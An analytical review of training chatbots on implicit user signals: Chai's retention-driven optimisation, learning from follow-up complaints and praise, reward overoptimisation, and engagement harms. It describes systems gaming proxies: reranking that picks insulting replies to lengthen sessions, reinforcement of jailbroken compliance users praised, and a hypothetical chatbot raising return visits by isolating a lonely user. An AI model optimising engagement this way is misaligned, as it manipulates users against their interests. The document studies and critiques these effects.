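Irvine and his co-authors say engagement and entertainment are the critical qualities to optimise in a social chatbot. Comparing its replies with a reference text would penalise original replies, and human evaluation is subjective, expensive and hard to do at scale. They assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, and note that companies commonly want to optimise retention.

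Retention has some merit as a training signal for companion apps. People use these apps partly for fun, so the chatbot doesn't have to be practically useful. A user who returns after a month has spent more time with it than a crowdworker who rates one message. Chai's own results show that retention also reveals some failures that conversation length misses.

The objection to this definition is that it counts a returning user as a success whatever the reason for returning. One person may return because she enjoys the stories, and another because he is lonely and finds it hard to stop. If the reward model made the second person's life worse while keeping him on the app, Chai's measures would record an improvement.

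Chai could have checked this easily, because it had already assigned thousands of people at random to different systems and followed them for a month. It could have used a short questionnaire to ask whether they were glad they had spent the time, how they were sleeping, or how often they saw friends. Even the star ratings would have helped. The paper defines the share of highly rated replies as a way of evaluating a chatbot, but never reports whether the reward models raised it.

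The researchers also trained reward models on the star ratings, and again measured only conversation length. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer, and one that predicted at least two stars made them 8.7% longer. Predicting the full four stars had almost no effect (1.2%, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points). The researchers conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

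That conclusion is plausible for conversation length. Most ratings were four stars, so the top rating may not distinguish well between a pleasant reply and an excellent one. But the tests can't show that explicit ratings are a worse guide to quality than continuation, because measuring conversation length favours a model trained on continuation.

### What Chai has optimised since

According to its published model timeline, Chai kept training on these signals and began changing the chatbot itself. In May 2023 it used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, to make chat sessions less likely to end. The next month it released a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce regeneration and lengthen sessions.

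The company reports that adopting DPO in 2024 raised engagement by 20%, and that adopting GRPO in 2025 raised it by another 15%. In November 2025 it began using larger models in this research "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime". It says both rose by 25% the following month. The company gives no experimental details for these figures, but they are good evidence of what it wanted to increase.

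In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a system that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. They acknowledged that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", so they added another engagement measure, the average time users spent on the app. The system beat each of its component models and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on time spent. They treat this result as evidence of higher-quality conversations.

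Chai has also studied how safety affects retention. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) used the edits that users make to a chatbot's replies to show what they would have preferred. They trained one model on all these edits and another only on edits that an automatic moderation tool classified as safe. A third system used the model trained on all edits but blocked unsafe messages before they appeared. Each system's safety score is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that a reply is safe.

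| System | Safety score | 30-day retention against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | – |
| Trained on safe edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with a filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and his co-authors conclude that a moderate amount of safety can please users. The filtered system supports this, because it was safer than the same model without a filter and retained more users. But the safest system retained fewer users than the least safe one. A company that chose only by retention would pick the filtered system, which scored eight points lower on safety than the safest one.

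The paper gives no margins of error. If the results were about as uncertain as those in Chai's earlier 30-day test, the seven-point differences between these systems could be due to chance. The researchers' data therefore give little support to their suggestion that retention peaks between safety scores of 62.2% and 70.2%.

The company published its main account of its safety methods two months later. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) describe testing each new character against thousands of old conversations and rejecting characters that produce unsafe replies. They measure the whole platform's safety by the share of words that appear on a list of terms related to hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. This share fell after three major updates, and they concluded from this that the model was safe to deploy.

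A word list can't support that conclusion. If someone describes a plan to stop taking their medicine and the chatbot replies "I believe in you", the word list may miss the exchange. A user who asks for help with thoughts of self-harm may raise the count even if the chatbot responds well. The measure also doesn't track how much time people spend on the app. In a February press release, Chai (2026) still referred readers to this framework for its "comprehensive methodology".

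Outside scrutiny has led to some changes, mostly to do with harmful content. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Chai now redirects users' prompts about certain harms as they arrive and has improved its tools for reporting problems. The regulator had examined four companion services and found that none had meaningful age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

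In July, while Apple was reviewing the app, Chai (2026) announced a new safety system that it said should protect users' "long-term wellbeing" as well as delight them. The same press release describes the app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI". Chai says its staff test the system by trying to bypass its safeguards. These tests can reveal how someone might misuse the chatbot, but not how months of ordinary use affect people, which would require following those users and asking them.

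## Learning from follow-up messages to general-purpose assistants

People who bring a task to an assistant often say what they thought of its last message because they still need the result, whereas people who chat with a companion app seldom do. They correct a wrong answer, complain about it, rephrase the question, or say thanks and move on. These follow-up messages are about the answer, so they should be a better guide to its quality than the user's mood or the length of the reply.

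Researchers disagree about whether to call these remarks explicit or implicit feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) calls them explicit because the text refers openly to the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls them implicit, the term Nam and her co-authors used for a developer's thanks.

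### What users write after an answer

Most of this research uses two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a website where people compare and test models. WildChat contains over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. WildChat is closer to everyday use, and its conversations are longer.

One of Don-Yehiya's team read 300 LMSYS conversations and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. There were 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them, of five kinds:

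- **Rephrasing (37):** the user puts the same request in other words.
- **Asking for clarification (24):** the user asks for something the answer should have included.
- **Correction (18):** the user points out a mistake and says how to fix it.
- **Complaint (13):** the user says the answer is wrong, without saying how.
- **Praise (9):** the user thanks the assistant or confirms the answer.

Praise is probably rare because, unlike correction, it doesn't help users get what they want from an assistant. Feedback of any kind was less common in conversations with Hancock's 2019 chatbot, where a comparable count found 11 pieces in 100 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the increase since then to better models, but the same incentive may also explain it, because people making small talk have less to correct.

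Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS. In the WildChat conversations, which they picked at random, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. A smaller share of second messages contained feedback in the LMSYS conversations (43 of 74), even though those conversations were already known to contain feedback.

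These rates are far above the 8% of turns with detectable sentiment in Google's coding logs, mostly because the definition is broader. A request for one more detail counts as negative feedback here, even if the user was happy with the answer so far.

### From a correction to a training pair

Suppose a user asks an assistant for code that charts monthly sales. The code draws bars without labelling the axes, and the user writes, "You forgot to label the y-axis, and could you make the bars green?" A developer can turn this message into training data in four steps.

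1. **Detection.** A language model reads the conversation along with definitions of the five kinds of feedback. It returns the relevant passage and its type, in this case a correction.
2. **Labelling.** The developer stores the request and the first answer with the label "bad". This is already enough for a reward model, or for KTO, the method that learns from yes-or-no labels.
3. **Rewriting.** A language model reads the request, the first answer and the complaint, then writes new code with a labelled axis and green bars.
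4. **Pairing.** The developer stores the original request with the new answer as "chosen" and the first answer as "rejected". The complaint stays out of the pair, because the next person who asks for a chart will not have complained yet.

DPO then trains the policy π on the pair by minimising

−ln σ(β·ln[π(chosen)/p(chosen)] − β·ln[π(rejected)/p(rejected)])

Here p is the prior model, β controls how strongly π is kept close to p, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, π equals p, so the difference is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training triples the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the difference becomes β·ln 6. With β = 0.1, that is 0.18, and the loss falls to 0.61.

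Training on the pair teaches the model to label axes, which most people would want, but also to make bars green, which only this user requested.

*WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset by Shi, Wang and colleagues, applies this procedure to WildChat. According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 first used conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down to derive rules for recognising satisfaction. It then applied the rules to 88,920 conversations and found dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%. The method therefore still relied partly on explicit ratings, as did the training of Hancock's classifier.

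### Finding the feedback

The detection step makes many mistakes. Don-Yehiya's detector, the open model Mixtral-8x7B, flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled LMSYS conversations, but only 58 matched the 101 that the human reader had marked. The detector did not confuse praise with complaints, though, and some of its false alarms were debatable.

The team then ran the detector on 334,319 conversations and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. If it was as accurate on these conversations as it had been before, a human reader would have marked only about 75,000 of those pieces as feedback.

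Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its instructions, to detect feedback in users' messages. It found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts, with no false alarms, but only 36% in whole conversations. Of the messages it flagged in whole conversations, 61% contained feedback, which is no better than chance because about 67% of all the messages in the test did.

This comparison may be too harsh, because the published results are inconsistent. The detector's reported accuracy is 42% for separating feedback from other messages and 55% for separating praise, complaints and other messages. The second task is harder, so the two figures can't come from scoring the same predictions in the same way.

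### What prompts praise

Praise can be a bad reason to reinforce an answer, even when it is detected correctly. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random requests from each of the two logs. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both logs. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused.

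In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise also scored lowest for quality. They averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific, realistic and demanding a request was, compared with 0.23 for requests that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. Many were attempts to get around a model's safety training, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise scored highest, at 0.33.

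Users might also complain when an assistant rightly refuses a request, but fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and these were about equally common after every kind of request. Most complaints therefore seem to concern the quality of the answer, so Liu and her co-authors concentrated on complaints.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

The researchers tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to logged requests in two ways. It wrote *fresh answers* from the request alone, and *revised answers* from the request, the original answer and the complaint.

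They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 answers of one kind. Vicuna was already a chat model, while Mistral had only general pretraining. GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers. WildBench has much longer questions from real users, and the team used 500 of them. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

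| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, praise and complaint labels (KTO) | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, random requests, fresh answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, fresh answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, revised answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
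| WildChat, praise and complaint labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaints, revised answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. Training on that model's fresh answers to random requests, without using any feedback, raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 3.09 to about 6.

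Choosing requests that had led to complaints added little. On MT-Bench, it helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral, with gains in two of four comparisons, although the paper's text reports three. On WildBench, it led to a loss in one comparison and made no clear difference in the others.

Using the content of the complaint had a larger effect, but the direction depended on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, revised answers scored higher than fresh ones in three of four comparisons, by up to 0.55 points, and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, they scored between 4 and 20 points lower in all four.

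Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because WildBench requests already say what the user wants. A revised answer includes something the training request did not ask for, so the model learns to guess what users have left unsaid. This can help with a short, vague question, but with a detailed one it leads the model away from the instructions, for example by adding green bars to a chart whose colours the user has already chosen.

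Training only on labels was no better. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score whichever log was used and barely changed its MT-Bench score. Mistral improved, but it had the most room to improve at chat in general.

### Studies with better results

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported much larger gains from training on praised answers alone. They used 8,448 of these answers to train three models that had not been trained to chat, and compared each model with itself before this training. A human annotator who did not know which model wrote which answer preferred the trained models in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. GPT-4 chose them in 65%, 74% and 78%.

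A model that cannot chat will benefit from almost any conversations, so the team also trained the largest model on the same number of random chats. GPT-4 preferred this model to the untrained version in 75% of comparisons, compared with 78% after training on praised answers and 79% after adding complaints with KTO. Feedback therefore seems to have contributed a small part of the gain, though the human annotator did not rate the random-chat model.

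Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that were already good assistants. They first trained these models on 491 *WildFeedback* pairs in which a complaint led to a revision that satisfied the user. Then, in each round, the current model was given a logged conversation that included the user's complaint and wrote an improved answer. They trained the model using DPO, with the improved answer as the chosen response and the logged one as the rejected response.

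The smaller model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds of training on about 11,000 complaints. The larger model's score rose from 55.1 to 58.4 after one round on about 4,000. Training on the first 491 pairs had barely changed either score, so the gain came from the later rounds.

The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark that a language model scores, rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after a correction for length. The correction is used because language models tend to prefer longer answers. The first 491 pairs had already produced 2.3 of those 3 points.

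*DRIFT*'s improved answers also drew on the content of complaints, and its models still gained on WildBench, so using that content need not do harm. The training method may explain the difference. Liu's models imitated everything in a revised answer, while *DRIFT* used DPO, which also teaches a model what to avoid. *DRIFT* also did better than a rival method whose rejected answers came from the model itself, which suggests that real failures are useful examples. The main results do not include a comparison with random logged answers as the rejected ones, which would show how much the complaints added.

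*WildReward* (2026) trained reward models using follow-up messages labelled by four levels of satisfaction, from rejection to thanks or praise. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion, at picking the better answer on standard tests. They did especially well on tests of correctness. The paper suggests that users tend to object to answers that are long and wrong. This is good evidence that follow-up messages reflect the accuracy of answers as well as users' moods.

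Meta's method, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), also uses a person's earlier conversations to teach the model what that user wants. The paper reports clear improvements over strong alternatives when measured user by user, and that feedback also helped on reasoning tasks. The experiments used a fixed log of conversations, so they did not test the paper's prediction that continually updating a deployed model would bring major gains.

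Zizhao Chen and colleagues' retrospective learning (2024) works in rounds. Liu and colleagues describe it as inferring from the user's next move whether the model's last action was right. They add that most methods of this kind have worked only within a narrow range of tasks.

### Which corrections apply to everyone

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) address cases like the green bars in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system splits a follow-up message into parts and labels each one. A part is a *Fix*, such as correcting a false statement, if an answer must include it to fully satisfy the original request. It is a *Spec* if it adds a compatible preference, like the green bars, that an answer could leave out and still fully satisfy that request. It is *Null* if it gives no reliable guidance, as with an unrelated new request.

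In 15,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model classified 19% of the feedback parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. If this classification is roughly right, only the Fixes, about a fifth of the feedback, should change how a model answers everyone.

The system learns Fixes and Specs separately. For Fixes, it trains a small set of extra weights by comparing word probabilities at each point in the logged answer. H is the original model's probability for the next word when it can see the Fix, and B is its probability when it can't. The trained version, G, never sees the Fix and minimises

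KL(G‖H) + λ·KL(G‖B)

The first term pulls G towards H, what the model would have written given the correction. The second keeps G close to B, the model's old behaviour, much as the KL penalty does. The optimal G is proportional to H^(1/(1+λ)) · B^(λ/(1+λ)), a weighted geometric average. For example, if there are only two possible next words, λ is 1, and the correction raises one word's probability from 20% to 80%, the trained model gives that word a probability of 50%.

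A second set of weights learns from the Specs. It reads each finished answer, then either leaves it alone or suggests a change.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the real conversations gained about 3.8 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Its knowledge and reasoning score stayed the same. When the researchers trained Fixes and Specs together, the gains shrank to about 1.7 and 0.8 points. This supports their explanation and fits Liu's WildBench results.

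The same system did better when a language model played the user. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and usable. The feedback passed this check in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real users. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how well such systems would do with real logs.

### Polite failures and hidden outcomes

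A small error rate can do more damage when a model keeps learning from its own work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night the model trained on the attempts that had apparently succeeded. He varied how the system judged success, and he scored the model from 0 to 100 on purchases it had not practised.

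When the true outcome guided training, the score rose from 13 to 63 within two weeks and stayed near there for a year. When the model judged its own work instead, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second. Also showing the model the user's reaction did not help, and in year-long runs that version ended at 5.

A separate model that saw only users' reactions did better until the simulated users became polite. One shopper, for whom the assistant had bought nothing, wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model scoring the reactions gave this message the top score. In three of five runs, the assistant was trained on one to three such messages on the first night, and its performance fell almost to zero the next day and never recovered.

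Kongsilp then had the reader first check whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this change, it misclassified 1% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 16%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but they had only about two examples a day to learn from, and by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause of the decline is unclear, because over 90% of those examples were real successes.

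Interpreting follow-up messages more accurately doesn't help when users don't know whether the assistant succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order correctly. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the model learned from were failures. After training, a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Even training on true successes lowered its score to 13%, perhaps because most of them came from one type of task.

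These models are very small and their users were simulated. The models learned little in the shop beyond finishing a purchase instead of wandering until time ran out. A large assistant would probably not collapse after three bad examples. Hidden outcomes are still a problem for large assistants, though, because people often ask them about things they can't check themselves, such as a legal question or a drug interaction.

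### Mouse and gaze

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say, since politeness doesn't influence their actions. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried this with mouse movements and webcam eye-tracking. Their dataset covers 1,336 questions that 59 paid workers asked four well-known models. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

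The answers were good enough that their text barely predicted which one people chose. Reward models using only the text identified the chosen answer about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 53% of the time. A simple classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People spent longer on answers they liked and read more of each one. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because readers had to scroll.

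The 64% accuracy is probably too high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the questions they later tested on. Accuracy was 61% when they used every measurement.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from mouse data without gaze raised the score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, perhaps because only the predictions came with confidence levels.

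Companies can easily collect mouse data, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage firms to track people without consent. The workers in the study were paid to read carefully and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task. Someone skimming for one fact, however, may leave a good answer sooner than a bad one.

### Who decided that the answers were better

Language models scored most of the gains in these studies, and their scores can depend on how much of the conversation they are given. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the assistant's first answer in the LMSYS log with its second attempt after a complaint. The reward model scored the second attempt higher 58% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 25% of the time when it was given only the original request. On WildChat, the figures were 74% and 29%.

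A benchmark that gives the scoring model only the request as context measures how well a response meets what a typical person might want, so it can miss an improvement that matters to one user. This explains the WildBench losses less well, though, because those requests state most of what the user wants.

Automatic scores can also differ from human judgments. One reward model scored Don-Yehiya's two smaller trained models higher in only 31% and 38% of comparisons, while the human annotator preferred them in 69% and 81.5%. Chang and colleagues compared a model trained with mouse and gaze data to one trained with text alone on 30 prompts. Under GPT-4.1-mini's scoring, both improved by an average of 0.47. Human raters judged that the first had improved and the second had become slightly worse, although the paper gives two different figures for the second.

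Li and colleagues trained on one part of a dataset of real feedback and tested on another, using *WildReward* to score the answers. This is a further problem because *WildReward* had learned from the same dataset and may share any errors in that feedback. Even so, the gain on that test was only about one point.

Their IFEval result is more convincing, because a program checks whether each answer follows the instructions, for example by counting words. IFEval measures only one part of what users want, but neither flattery nor a longer answer can raise the score by itself. The human preferences in Don-Yehiya's study also don't depend on a scoring model, though they come from one person comparing the trained models with untrained ones.

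The users who complained are best placed to judge a retrained model. Researchers working from public logs have no practical way to show it to them, but a company could ask its own users, as Chai could have done in its randomised tests.

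## Why a signal can rise while users are served worse

Developers optimise a signal because it tends to be higher when users are better served. Once they start choosing replies to raise the signal, that relationship can weaken or reverse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote the usual wording of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy so far that what it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

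A signal can rise while users are served worse in four ways. Choosing the highest-scoring reply also selects for errors that inflate the score. The same reaction can have a good or a bad cause. A chatbot can change its users instead of serving them better. And the people it serves worst can leave, so the developer stops getting data from them.

### High scores that are partly luck

Suppose that each candidate reply has a true value V, and that the reward model's score is V plus an independent error Z. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, a reply with score s has an expected true value of

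s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If V and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 2.64. Its expected true value is half of that, 1.32. The other half is luck.

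If the reward model's errors are three times as large, the winning score rises to 5.91 but the expected true value falls to 0.59.

Errors of this kind waste effort, but they don't make the chatbot worse. Gao and colleagues point out that the expected true value still rises with the score, so a decline must have another cause or come from errors that break the assumptions. A few huge errors would be enough to cause a decline. If the scores are perfect except that one reply in a hundred gets an undeserved bonus of 10, the average true value of the winner is 1.54 with 20 candidates but only 1.09 with 100, because among 100 candidates a reply with the bonus usually wins.

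### How far a reward model can be trusted

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true value of many replies, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at that scale. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

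The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold score for reranking followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d). The researchers chose the reranking formula after trying up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

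Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher peak gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not raise the gold score that the chatbot reached at a given distance from the initial model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They calculate that collecting fresh labels in several rounds should reduce this error.

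These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

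Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can optimise a reward with a given amount of data. They assume that the true values of replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy whose KL divergence from the original chatbot is at most K nats can then raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K). For a policy that picks the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies, K is 2.05, so the limit is 2.02σ. Picking by true value would gain 1.87σ.

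The amount of data also limits the gain, which cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) with M comparisons, where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given request. A developer should therefore increase K only about as fast as the logarithm of M, because increasing it faster risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The largest gain from reranking closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

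The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels. This is encouraging for implicit signals, which are often wrong about individual replies. But the noisy labels still favoured the better reply on average. Gao and colleagues likewise left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. With user reactions, that mismatch may be a larger problem than random noise.

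### One reaction with two causes

Since both interest and anger make people write more, choosing replies for length can either raise or lower their value to the user.

Suppose 79% of a chatbot's candidate replies are plain, 20% are interesting and 1% are insulting. Users answer them with 10, 20 and 30 words respectively. An interesting reply is worth 1 to the user, a plain one 0 and an insulting one −1. The reward model perfectly predicts the length of the user's answer, and the system sends the candidate with the longest predicted answer.

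| Candidates | Average words from user | Interesting replies | Insulting replies | Average value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 57.1% | 3.9% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 81.0% | 9.6% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 80.9% | 18.2% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 23.9 | 60.5% | 39.5% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 26.3 | 36.6% | 63.4% | −0.27 |

Users' messages get longer with each increase in the number of candidates, but the value to users peaks at about 11 candidates and eventually becomes negative. At first, reranking mostly replaces plain replies with interesting ones. Once nearly every set of candidates includes an interesting reply, reranking can only make users' messages longer by choosing insults more often.

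A developer who checked the original log would have thought length was an excellent signal, because 95% of the answers with at least 20 words followed an interesting reply. More data would not help, because the reward model makes no mistakes. The developer would have to limit the number of candidates or add a signal that separates interest from anger, such as the sentiment signal in the BlenderBot study.

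### Staying longer than intended

People may continue a long session because they are getting something out of it or because they find it hard to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that mistakes the second reason for the first to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them, when the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

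Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and measures value by what the reflective part wants. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability q. The impulsive part carries on regardless with probability p, which the researchers call *moreishness*. If an item is worth v on average and the time it takes is worth W, then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

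value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers what follows, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item. Session length alone can't show which term has grown.

The researchers had feeds and videos in mind, but an item could also be a chatbot's reply. Suppose W is 1, q is 0.8, and a developer can make replies both more enjoyable and harder to leave, so that v = 1.2 + 0.8p. When p is 0, a session lasts five replies and is worth 1 to the user. When p is 0.5, it lasts six replies and is worth 2. At 0.75 it lasts eight replies but is worth only 1 again, and at 0.8 it lasts nine and is worth 0.2. Just above 0.8, the value becomes negative and the user stops opening the app, so the developer sees sessions grow steadily longer until usage suddenly collapses.

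The platform in this model has no profit motive and wants to make users happy, but it infers what they want from what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues also find that this works well enough when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise, maximising engagement can favour moreish content or content that takes longer to give users what they came for. The second is a clear risk for assistants, because a chatbot that spreads an answer over six messages will have longer sessions than one that gives it in a single message.

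They suggest running surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If user satisfaction rises with session length only up to a point, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare this with how long they stayed.

The paper has no data to test its model, which assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. Real users may misjudge this, especially when they are lonely or new to a product. Engagement could then keep rising long after the product had become bad for them, without the collapse that would alert the developer.

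Users who understand the system could try to train it by ignoring content that holds their attention but isn't what they prefer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how often they would have to do this. If one kind of content holds a user's attention four times as long as the kind she prefers, she has to ignore it more than three-quarters of the time before the algorithm gains by changing its recommendations. This is even harder when other users with different interests have shaped the algorithm's default recommendations.

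### Evidence from Twitter's feed

Some of the best evidence on these problems comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

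The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
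| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. For political tweets, the ranking therefore fits the toy example, because engagement rises while people see content they want less. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so the study doesn't show that engagement is a worthless signal.

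The study has important limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. Milli and colleagues also looked at a single point in time, and they note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no lasting effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. Engagement ranking also does not favour everything divisive. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a Twitter experiment on about two million users in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources but did not appear to favour extreme groups.

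Provoking users is probably a less effective way to raise the signal for a chatbot than for a feed, and agreeing with them a more effective one. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, so a user can be furious with the author and still keep scrolling. A user angered by a chatbot is usually angry at the chatbot itself, and can easily close the app. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can also write a new reply for each person, using what that person has just told it.

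### When the chatbot changes the user

In the examples so far, users react to each kind of reply in a fixed way. But conversations can also change people's moods, beliefs and habits, which in turn affect the signal. A policy can therefore raise its reward by changing the user, even if its replies get no better.

Suppose a lonely man opens a companion app on 50% of the days when he has plans with friends and on 90% of the days when he doesn't. If the chatbot encourages him to call people, he has plans on 60% of days and opens the app on 66%. If it tells him that his friends don't understand him, he has plans on 20% of days and opens the app on 82%. The second chatbot would score higher on return visits, but only because it has made him more isolated.

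This can happen without the developer intending it. If the log contains both kinds of reply, and the users who got the discouraging kind came back more often, training on return visits will make discouraging replies more common.

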